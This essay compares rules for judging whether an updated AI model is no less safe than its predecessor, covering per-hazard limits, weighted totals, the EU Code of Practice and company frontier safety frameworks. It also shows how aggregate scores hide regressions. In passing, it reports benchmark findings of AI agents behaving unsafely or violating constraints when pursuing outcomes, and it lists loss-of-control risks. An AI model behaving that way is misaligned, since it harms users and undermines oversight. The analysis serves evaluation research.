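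3. Therefore the new version's weapons risk is acceptable.

In the invented example, unsafe replies about weapons rise from 2 to 6 per thousand, which makes the second step false. The fall in harassment belongs to another branch of the argument, so it cannot make this step true. Since the top-level claim depends on every branch, the developer no longer has an argument for it.

The regression means the developer can no longer rely on the old evidence, but it does not prove that the new version is unsafe. If the developer had argued from the start that any rate below 10 per thousand was acceptable, that argument would still hold at a rate of 6. The developer could also add a filter and argue from the filter's test results. Judging each hazard separately is therefore more a rule about the burden of proof than a ban on release. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly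 points out that even a statistically proven net benefit may not hold after a software update that introduces a major safety problem.

The structure of safety cases cannot by itself settle which rule is right. A defender of global equivalence can point out that a developer could put a claim about total expected harm at the top of the tree, and a loss in one hazard would then be just one term in a sum. But it matters that many of the institutions that judge safety look at particular faults. Courts decide guilt on the facts of the case, and Koopman and Widen note that saving 1000 lives does not excuse a homicide. They also say that the US road safety regulator mostly acts through recalls for specific dangerous behaviours, such as Tesla cars not coming to a full stop at stop signs, and would have to expand its traditional approach dramatically to ban a vehicle for its overall crash rate. British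 regulators likewise tend to ask whether a company could have reduced a particular risk further.

A developer whose model has a good overall safety total could therefore still lose a lawsuit over the one hazard that got worse. This is a practical reason to keep the evidence for each hazard separate, though legal practices developed for individual wrongdoing may be a poor guide to choosing between two versions of a product.

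### A rule without weights

In the first example, the result under global equivalence depended on whether help with weapons was weighted more than 8.75 times as heavily as each other category. A developer who has already seen the results can choose a weight of 5 and defend it in good faith, because there is no agreed figure. An outsider could not tell whether the developer chose that weight on its merits or because of the result it produces. Per-hazard non-regression does not require the developer to choose a weight.

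The choice of weights can change the result of a comparison between automated and human drivers. To be fair, the comparison has to weight the human crash figures by road type, weather, vehicle age and other factors. Koopman and Widen report that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Some researchers have suggested that an automated driver would be tolerable if it were four or five times safer than a human, so a company could meet or miss that target by choosing a different mix of roads for its baseline.

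Under the per-hazard rule, a developer can still influence the result by choosing which tests to run and how large a difference to ignore. Publishing the hazard weights before testing removes most of the temptation to adjust them. The argument is therefore a strong objection to choosing weights after seeing the results, but a much weaker one to using weights at all.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code of Practice

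The EU code sets out in detail how to compare models hazard by hazard. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code appeared on July 10, 2025, and gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

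Appendix 2 of that chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The status always applies "with regard to a systemic risk", so a developer must establish it separately for each risk. Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer must also look for other systemic risks, which could include threats to privacy or public mental health. A model that qualifies for manipulation could still fail to qualify for cyberattacks, however much it has improved on manipulation.

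The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must have received the report. Models that were on the market before the code appeared are exempt from this requirement, which is a weakness because a developer may compare a new model with one that never went through the assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the code assumes if the developer built it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

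The first condition is that the developer, after identifying how the risk could lead to harm, does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. For example, if the new model can operate a computer by itself and its predecessor could only write text, there may be new routes to a cyberattack. The comparison would then fail this condition, whatever the test scores.

The second condition is that none of the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks may be higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Lower scores are safer here because the benchmarks measure capability, and a model that does better on a test of laboratory troubleshooting could give more help to somebody making a pathogen. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

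The third condition requires the developer to consider the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and access to tools. There must be no known difference that makes a material increase in the risk reasonably foreseeable, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. For the second and third conditions, the developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

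The word "all" in the second condition makes the test stricter than a comparison of averages. A developer cannot use a lower score on one cyber benchmark to make up for a clearly higher score on another. On a plain reading, it cannot use better safeguards either. A new version that is much better at finding software vulnerabilities would miss the second condition even if it refused far more requests to exploit them, which could lower its failure rate on harmful prompts. New flagship models are usually more capable than their predecessors, so they will probably seldom qualify for the status on risks that grow with capability. The status looks more useful for smaller or cheaper versions.

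Qualifying reduces four duties:

| Duty | What the developer may omit | When |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Tests by independent outside evaluators | For the risk in question |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Free access for outside evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For the risk in question |
| Regular reporting (Measure 7.6) | The six-monthly update that the AI Office receives on a developer's most capable models | Only if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
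| Publication (Measure 10.2) | A public summary of the model's safety report | If the model qualifies; the text does not say for how many risks |

Under Measure 10.2, a developer whose models all qualify may also omit the public summary of its general safety framework. Qualifying adds one duty, which is to justify in the developer's report to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

Samwald and colleagues set the conditions for releasing a model in Measures 4.1 and 4.2, not in Appendix 2. A developer may release a model only if each identified systemic risk is acceptable and the overall systemic risk is acceptable too. These are absolute tests, and the developer must set and justify the criteria. The risk of cyberattacks, for example, must be acceptable whether or not it is higher than the previous model's. The comparison with the previous model only determines how much outside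 scrutiny and reporting the new model needs. Because each risk must be acceptable on its own, a good result on one cannot make up for an unacceptable result on another.

The text of Appendix 2 does not appear to have changed since publication. The European Commission presents the July 2025 version on its page about the code and mentions no revision. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 28, 2026) interprets another part of the chapter and still uses the original numbering.

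In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. These clauses make a related kind of comparison, generally judging a model by the risk it adds to what other models already pose. The guidance concerns how the code is applied and does not change the wording of Appendix 2. The experts who led the drafting asked the Commission for regular reviews, for example every two years, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. On that schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027.

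### The objection that the rule blocks improvements

The main objection to requiring a new model to be no worse on each hazard is that the rule can keep a more harmful older model in service while the developer fixes a single category in its replacement. The case for judging the total rests on the same objection.

Whether a gain on one hazard can offset a loss on another depends partly on whether both come from the same change. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, while the computer driver makes each car more dangerous. They call this a "risk subsidy" because the braking offsets the harm that the computer driver adds. The fleet passes a comparison of totals, even though the same cars would be safer with the automatic braking and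 no computer driver. They also cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

An AI developer could do the same by releasing a new privacy filter together with a model that gives more help with weapons. The total risk might fall, but the developer could have added the filter to the old model. Here the per-hazard rule doesn't block any worthwhile improvement, since it only requires the developer to separate the improvement from the regression. The objection still holds when one round of training produced both changes and nobody can separate them.

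The harm from delay also depends on what happens after a model fails the rule. A flat veto imposes the full delay. Under the EU code, a model that does not meet the conditions of Appendix 2 goes through more outside testing and reporting, and the developer can still release it if the risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If those days delayed the release by a month, about 35 more people would be harmed in the invented example, and fewer if the evaluators worked while the developer finished the model. Accepting that harm seems reasonable to check a threefold rise in help with weapons, but would be much harder to justify for a slight rise in rude replies. The objection therefore succeeds against a veto that covers every category, however minor.

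Critics also say that the rule's result depends on how the developer draws the categories, as the earlier example of merging harassment with weapons help shows. The best remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the categories, or at least to fix the list before testing. The EU code does this in part by requiring every signatory to assess four named risks. Global equivalence is less sensitive to merging if the weights reflect real harm, but a single weight for weapons and harassment together would hide the same loss. Neither rule covers hazards that are missing from the list.

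## Rules that allow offsetting within limits

A developer can also allow offsetting up to a limit. It can set that limit in several ways, and these give different results for the invented example, in which weapons failures rise from 2 to 6 per 1,000 prompts while the other three rates fall.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum level of safety that a model must meet in one category, regardless of gains in others. When developers measure safety by failure rates, the floor is expressed as a maximum rate cᵢ. The new version must satisfy global equivalence and also keep its failure rate r′ᵢ ≤ cᵢ in every protected category.

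With a ceiling of 5 weapons failures per 1,000, the new version fails because it has 6, and it would fail even if the developer had eliminated harassment. If a repair brought the weapons rate down to 5, the developer could offset the remaining rise with the gains elsewhere, unless help with weapons weighed more than about 11.7 times as much as each of the other categories.

The main weakness of a floor is that it allows the rate to rise by any amount up to the ceiling. A developer whose previous model was very safe can let the weapons rate rise to two and a half times its old level and still comply.

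A ceiling on failures can also block an improvement. Suppose the old model had 8 weapons failures per 1,000, the new version has 6, and everything else improved. The update would pass under both global equivalence and per-hazard non-regression, but it would fail a ceiling of 5 per 1,000, leaving the more dangerous model in service. To avoid this, the developer has to either apply the ceiling to the old model and withdraw it, or make an exception for updates that bring the rate closer to the ceiling.

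### Margins

A margin, the largest worsening that still counts as "no worse", can be absolute (r′ᵢ ≤ rᵢ + m) or relative (r′ᵢ ≤ (1 + k) rᵢ). With an absolute margin of 5 per 1,000, the limit for weapons is 7, so the rise from 2 to 6 passes. With a relative margin of 50%, the limit is 3, so the same rise fails.

For harassment, the absolute margin would allow a rise from 40 to 45 per 1,000, and the relative margin a rise to 60. The two give the same limit when the predecessor's rate is 10 per 1,000, and below that the absolute margin is more lenient. That makes it a poor fit for rare, grave failures, because it would let a rate of 2 per 1,000 more than triple, to 7. A relative margin has a different problem at very low rates, because if the predecessor had no failures, a single failure in the new version would count as a regression.

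A margin alone also doesn't require any gain in return for a loss. A version with five more failures per 1,000 on each of the four hazards would still pass under an absolute margin of 5. A developer who wants to allow offsetting, and not just excuse small losses, must also require that the total does not rise.

### Severity classes

A developer can sort hazards into classes by how bad their worst outcomes are and allow offsetting only within a class. The weighted total for each class must not rise. If help with weapons is the only hazard in the top class and it increases, nothing can offset the increase and the new version fails. A more permissive variant also lets improvements in a more serious class offset increases in a less serious one. A large fall in weapons help could then make up for some extra harassment, but not the reverse. The French tramway rule on collective accidents, described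 earlier, works in a similar way.

The result depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between classes. Self-harm advice is hard to place because it can kill people, though rarely many at once. If the top class covers all hazards that can kill, it includes both self-harm advice and weapons help. The sum of their rates falls from 32 to 26, so the new version passes unless weapons help is weighted more than 2.5 times as heavily as self-harm advice. If the top class covers only hazards that can kill thousands, the new version fails.

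### Priority order

Under a priority order, which economists call a lexicographic order, the developer ranks the hazards by severity and compares the two versions on the most severe one first. It considers the next hazard only if the versions tie. In the example, help with weapons ranks first and got worse, so the developer rejects the new version without looking at the other three categories.

Two versions rarely have the same measured weapons failure rate, so that rate would determine almost every release decision. The developer would have to accept a version whose weapons rate fell from 2.0 to 1.9 even if its harassment rate rose from 40 to 400. Under global equivalence, the developer would reject that version unless weapons failures were given at least 3,600 times the weight of harassment failures.

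The developer could treat small differences as ties, but then the comparisons can go round in a circle. Suppose that a gap of up to 1 per 1,000 on weapons counts as a tie, and that self-harm comes next in the order:

| Version | Weapons failures | Self-harm failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 30 |
| B | 2.8 | 25 |
| C | 3.6 | 20 |

B beats A and C beats B, both on self-harm, but A beats C because the gap on weapons is now 1.6.

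### Veto thresholds

ELECTRE is a family of methods for choosing between options that score differently on several criteria. The French operations researcher Bernard Roy published the first of them in 1968. The methods test whether there is enough support for the statement that one option is at least as good as another, in which case the first option "outranks" the second. In versions with a veto threshold, an option has to pass two tests:

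1. **Concordance.** Add up the weights of all the criteria on which the first option is at least as good as the second, and divide by the total weight. The result must reach a chosen majority.
2. **No veto.** The first option must not be worse than the second on any criterion by more than that criterion's veto threshold.

The new version in the example is at least as good as its predecessor in three of the four categories, so with equal weights its concordance is 0.75, which is enough if the required majority is 0.7. But if the veto threshold for weapons is 3 per 1,000, the rise of 4 exceeds it, and the new version does not outrank its predecessor. The predecessor doesn't outrank the new version either, because its concordance is 0.25. In ELECTRE, the two versions are then incomparable. This result supports neither the claim that the new version is "no worse" nor the claim that the old one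 is better.

ELECTRE's weights work like votes. Global equivalence requires an exchange rate between harassment and weapons help, whereas ELECTRE requires only a voting weight for each category. The disadvantage is that the vote ignores the size of the gains. A fall in harassment from 40 to 39 counts as much as a fall from 40 to 20, so three trivial gains could outvote a rise in weapons failures from 2 to 4.9. In some later variants, such as ELECTRE III, a loss counts more heavily as it approaches the veto threshold.

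### Thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

The large AI developers already treat a few catastrophic hazards differently from other hazards, through company policies called frontier safety frameworks that cover the most severe risks from advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of a dozen companies. Most of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without new safeguards.

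Three of the main texts are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each sets its thresholds one domain at a time, though the domains differ:

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
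| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI systems | Under study | Yes | Yes, at a lower "tracked" level |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

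These policies resemble floors because a model's low risk in one domain cannot offset high risk in another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model therefore needed stronger cyber safeguards, no matter how little it could help with biological weapons.

A capability threshold triggers a requirement for safeguards. The actual limit on risk is the level that may remain once those safeguards are in place, which the companies mostly describe with words such as "acceptable" rather than a number. The threshold is also hard to state precisely. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who follow the EU code, offers a measurable one for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it solves, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight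 hours.

The frameworks also resemble severity classes. OpenAI limits its main framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic leaves harms that are not catastrophic to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind leaves them to its wider safety practices. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for harassment or ordinary privacy failures, so a developer can use its own judgement to weigh a worse result on one of these against a better result on another.

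Developers can place the boundary of the top class very differently. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework includes risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, and loss of control, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI's 2025 framework had already dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk.

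OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, which require, among other things, that the harm be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the need for a society-wide response doesn't relieve the company of its own responsibility. The objection seems right, but it doesn't show that a test before release could measure the danger. OpenAI says it can deal with manipulation better by monitoring models in use.

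### Predecessors and competitors as the reference

Google DeepMind comes closest to comparing each model with the previous one. After its first full assessment of a model, it assesses a later version in full only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It compares the later version with the last one it assessed in full, which may be several updates old. Anthropic similarly publishes a new risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

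Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, including filters and access controls. This commitment covers the company's safeguards, not the resulting risk, which could still rise if a new model were more capable and its filters were only as strong as before.

Some thresholds use a fixed date as the reference instead of the predecessor. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with known biological threats with what the tools available in 2021 gave, and compares its effect on AI research with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on how scarce the necessary expertise would be if people had only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed reference counts all the progress since that date, not just the latest step from the predecessor.

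All three companies also allow comparisons with other models on the market. When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk of misuse, it considers what other public models can do and how well they are protected. It reasons that if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, releasing another such model probably adds little risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise.

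Anthropic gives the fullest argument for comparisons with competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer commits to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant.

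This argument has some force for a company whose rivals have released equally dangerous models. But several companies could each point to the others and all lower standards that they could have kept by acting together. A comparison with competitors also cannot support a "no worse than the previous model" claim, because a new version may add little to the risk from rival models and still be much more dangerous than its predecessor.

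### Objections from both sides

Defenders of global equivalence object that these rules need the same kind of value judgement as weights. In the example, one change of setting reverses each result (with equal weights wherever the rule needs them):

| Rule | Setting | Result | Setting that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for weapons | Ceiling of 5 per 1,000 | Fails | Ceiling of 6 or more |
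| Absolute margin | 5 per 1,000 | Passes | Less than 4 |
| Relative margin | 50% | Fails | 200% or more |
| Severity classes | Weapons in their own class | Fails | Weapons and self-harm in one class |
| Priority order | Weapons first | Fails | Any other hazard first |
| Veto threshold for weapons | 3 per 1,000 | Fails | 4 or more |

Margins can be another form of weights. Suppose a developer wants every margin to allow the same harm, say one extra person harmed a month. Using the earlier estimates of the harm from one more failure per 1,000 prompts in each category, the developer has to set the margins at 0.5 per 1,000 for self-harm, 1 for privacy, 2 for harassment and 10 for weapons. Anyone who finds a margin of 10 for weapons absurd is rejecting the harm estimates used as weights.

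Floors face a related objection. Raising weapons failures from 5 to 6 per 1,000 would harm an expected 0.1 more people a month, yet a ceiling of 5 would block an update that does this while sparing 35 people elsewhere. No set of finite weights could justify blocking an update at 5.1 failures per 1,000 while allowing unrestricted offsetting at 4.9.

One reply is that a floor requires less agreement than a full set of weights. People who cannot agree on how many harassing messages equal one piece of weapons advice may still agree that 5 weapons failures per 1,000 is the most they would tolerate. The figure of 0.1 people also depends on the guess that an average attack harms 100 people, and a floor is useful when nobody trusts that guess. This is a good defence of floors for catastrophic hazards, but a weaker one for privacy leaks, where a developer can estimate the harm fairly well and a sharp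 cut-off mostly adds arbitrariness.

Defenders of per-hazard non-regression object that a margin is a small permitted regression, and that a developer who uses the whole margin at every release can end up far from where it started. A floor can permit a large regression in a single release. If help with weapons rises from 2 to 5 per 1,000, calling the model "no worse" will probably mislead users, even if the new rate is within the developer's limit. The developer can answer this objection by publishing both rates and making a more exact claim, such as that the model is safer overall and still below its limit for weapons.

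Developers also have a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger burdensome requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this problem in Anthropic's earlier policy, under which reaching a higher threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. OpenAI reduces the problem by sometimes treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule this out, so that doubt leads to more safeguards.

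However, the developer still decides how much doubt there is. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind also says its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the framework an improvement on the previous version but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

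Developers can also move the thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research in July. Under the July wording, the research threshold is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect when progress becomes self-reinforcing, which is a reasonable aim. OpenAI is also changing its limits. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after concluding that Astra might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

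Such revisions may well improve the thresholds, since early ones rested on little experience. But a developer that revises a limit when a model is close to it has the same freedom as one that chooses weights after seeing the results. The developer could remove much of that freedom by applying the old limit to any model already in testing and the new one only to later models.

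## How an overall score hides a loss in one category

An outsider needs a separate result for each hazard to apply a floor, a margin or a veto to it, and a single overall score does not provide one. Someone who accepts global equivalence may not mind, because larger gains can fairly outweigh a loss if the weights reflect real harm. But an overall score can also improve for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a change in the test prompts, and it is then misleading whether hazards are judged separately or together.

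### Cancellation

In the invented example, the total fell even though help with weapons tripled. In general, a weighted total improves despite a loss of d in category i whenever the weighted gains in the other categories add up to more than wᵢ d.

Averaging also makes a loss in one category look smaller, even when nothing else improves. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents (models that act through software tools) on 16 kinds of risk, with 67 scenarios each. The agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs overall, but in 77.9% of runs where the task contained misleading information. With 16 equally weighted categories, a rise of 16 percentage points in one category raises the average by only one point. A developer that allowed a one-point margin on the total would call that "no worse". The paper compares newer models with older ones by their overall rate,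 on which Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than earlier versions, so the comparison doesn't show whether either model got worse on any of the 16 risks.

Google's Gemma models provide an example of cancellation in real test results. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* breaks down the attack success rate into seven categories:

| Category | Gemma 2 | Gemma 4 | Change (points) |
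|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 47.2% | 1.9% | −45.3 |
| Illegal activity | 21.3% | 0.0% | −21.3 |
| Copyright | 34.3% | 25.0% | −9.3 |
| Chemical and biological | 7.4% | 0.0% | −7.4 |
| General harm | 4.2% | 0.0% | −4.2 |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 1.9% | +1.9 |
| Misinformation | 16.7% | 52.8% | +36.1 |
| Overall | 19.0% | 12.3% | −6.7 |

From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the overall attack success rate fell by about a third, but attacks involving misinformation succeeded more than three times as often. If misinformation counts more than about 2.4 times as much as each of the other categories, Gemma 4 scores worse overall than Gemma 2. People could easily disagree by that much about how harmful misinformation is compared with copyright violations.

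The misinformation figure for Gemma 4 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 31 points across three searches. The comparison also skips Gemma 3, against which misinformation attacks succeeded 79.6% of the time, so Gemma 4 improved on its immediate predecessor in that category. Gemma 4 did worse than Gemma 3 only on copyright, and that was because one search reached 69.4% while the other two reached only 2.8%.

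Gains and losses can cancel in the same way when severity grades are averaged. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a public agency could compare the safety of models when no test with agreed correct answers exists for its language. One model plays a user and probes the model under test, and another grades each conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for the safest outcome. The overall score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In the paper's Norwegian set of 36 scenarios, one conversation dropping from 4 to 0 would lower the score by 2.8 points, and four others improving by one grade each would offset that loss. The paper therefore reports the share of critical failures separately.

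The researchers had no correct answers to check against, so they tested the scoring method itself. It reliably separated ordinary models from copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The model under test explained more of the variation in scores than the prober or the grader, and scores settled to within about a point over ten runs. These checks show that the scores respond to a model's behaviour, but they do not show that the scenarios match the harms a Norwegian agency would face.

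Gautam and colleagues then compared two rival models, Borealis and Gemma 3. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher overall and had fewer critical failures, 15.3% against 22.8%. In the scenarios about language, however, its critical failure rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's. A better overall score could hide a similar loss when a developer compares an update with its predecessor.

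### A change in the mix of test prompts

An overall score can also rise when every category gets worse. Suppose a developer tests the predecessor on 100 prompts in each of two categories, and later tests the new version on 180 prompts from the easier category and 20 from the harder one:

| Category | Prompts, old test | Safe replies, predecessor | Prompts, new test | Safe replies, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
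| Easier | 100 | 90% | 180 | 88% |
| Harder | 100 | 50% | 20 | 48% |
| Overall | 200 | 70% | 200 | 84% |

The overall rate rose by 14 points although the rate in both categories fell by 2 points, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The predecessor would have scored 86% on the new mix of prompts, so changing the prompts added 16 points and changing the model subtracted 2.

A developer can have good reasons to change a test, such as dropping prompts that have leaked into training data. It then has to run the previous model on the new test as well for the comparison to be valid. Gautam and colleagues treat any change to the scenarios, the prober or the grader as creating a new measuring instrument, and say its scores should not be compared directly with the old ones.

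The same problem can arise in data from real use. If a new version attracts millions of people who want help with homework, unsafe replies will make up a smaller share of its replies even if the model handles dangerous requests exactly as before.

Separate results for each category prevent this mistake only if the mix within each category also stays the same. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* covers programs that 32 models wrote for 119 tasks in five languages. One type of weakness, failing to check a digital signature properly, appeared in 73% of the working Go programs but only 4% of the working Python programs. In Python, the standard way of decoding a signed token requires the programmer to name an algorithm. A test with equal numbers of working Go and Python programs would give a failure rate of 38.5%. If four-fifths were in Python, the rate would be about 18%, even with the same models.

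Even when the mix of prompts stays fixed, each category counts toward the overall score in proportion to its number of prompts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* has 40 scenarios, of which 19 concern healthcare and drug trials and four concern finance. A fall of 10 points in misbehaviour on the healthcare scenarios would cancel a rise of 47.5 points on the finance ones. A developer that used the overall score for a release decision would give healthcare nearly five times the weight of finance, whether or not it meant to.

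### Saturated categories

A test category is saturated when the models get almost everything right, so their results can hardly differ. Suppose nine of ten categories are saturated, with the old and new versions both 99% safe in each, and the safe rate in the tenth falls from 60% to 40%. The average falls only from 95.1% to 93.1%. Both versions look very safe on average, although the new one fails 60% of the time in the tenth category.

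*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models against ten safety policies, with 25 prompts for each. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Across all the models, 95.7% of replies were safe on misinformation, but only 24.3% were safe on privacy and impersonation. A model that failed every privacy and impersonation prompt but was perfect in the other nine categories would score 90%, higher than any model in the study. Those models are no longer current, but a developer that averages ten categories today could still report a high score for a model that fails one of them completely.

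A category's failure rate can also be so high already that it cannot get much worse. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, nearly every working program that wrote user input to a log let an attacker forge log entries, whichever model had written it. This category would therefore pass per-hazard non-regression at nearly every update, and passing would be very little evidence of safety.

Easy prompts can also hide differences within a category. In the Gemma study, standard harmful prompts, sent without a search for better attacks, succeeded 5.2% of the time against Gemma 2 and 4.6% against Gemma 4, a gap of 0.6 points. With the search, the gap was 6.7 points. A developer that used only the standard prompts could have missed most of the change, whether it was an improvement or a regression.

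### What Xu and Wu found behind the totals

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of the gains and losses behind an overall score. It covers three upgrades among OpenAI's models: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to Sol. The 900 test items came from three public benchmarks, with 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), 100 olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH hard) and 300 tests of following instructions (IFBench). None of these benchmarks measures safety, so the results show how much an average can hide, but not how often updates make a model more dangerous.

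A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so Xu and Wu put each item to each model 50 times. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if it met two conditions:

1. **Statistical significance.** A Fisher exact test on the numbers of right and wrong answers had to find a difference that chance would rarely produce. Xu and Wu corrected for the large number of items, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.
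2. **Size.** The rate of correct answers had to change by at least 20 percentage points. An item that went from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 38 would not count, however significant the difference.

To check the procedure, they shuffled the answers between the two versions at random 1,000 times and reanalysed them. In all nine comparisons, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes at all, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the changes they found:

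| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in total (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
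| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, some items got reliably better and others got reliably worse. Between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse in the six comparisons where the total rose, and up to 10.7% got reliably better in the three where it fell. The direct upgrade to Sol lowered the instruction-following score by only 2 points, yet almost a quarter of the items changed.

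The size of a loss also depends on what counts as a failure. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 under looser grading that ignored small differences in format. The drop would be a real problem for a company whose software reads the replies, but a person reading them might not notice it.

Xu and Wu credit Echterhoff and colleagues with formalising "negative flips", which are items that a model gets right before an update and wrong after it. A developer can easily count these by asking each version every question once, but the count is unreliable. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per item at random from each model, they found 175 negative flips across the nine comparisons. Only 87 of these items had reliably got worse, and eight had reliably improved. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 items that had reliably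 got worse.

These shares probably overstate how much would change on an ordinary benchmark, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' scores could readily rise or fall. They screened candidate tests for items that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. On the mathematics test they chose, 21 of 30 sampled items qualified, compared with only two on MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test.

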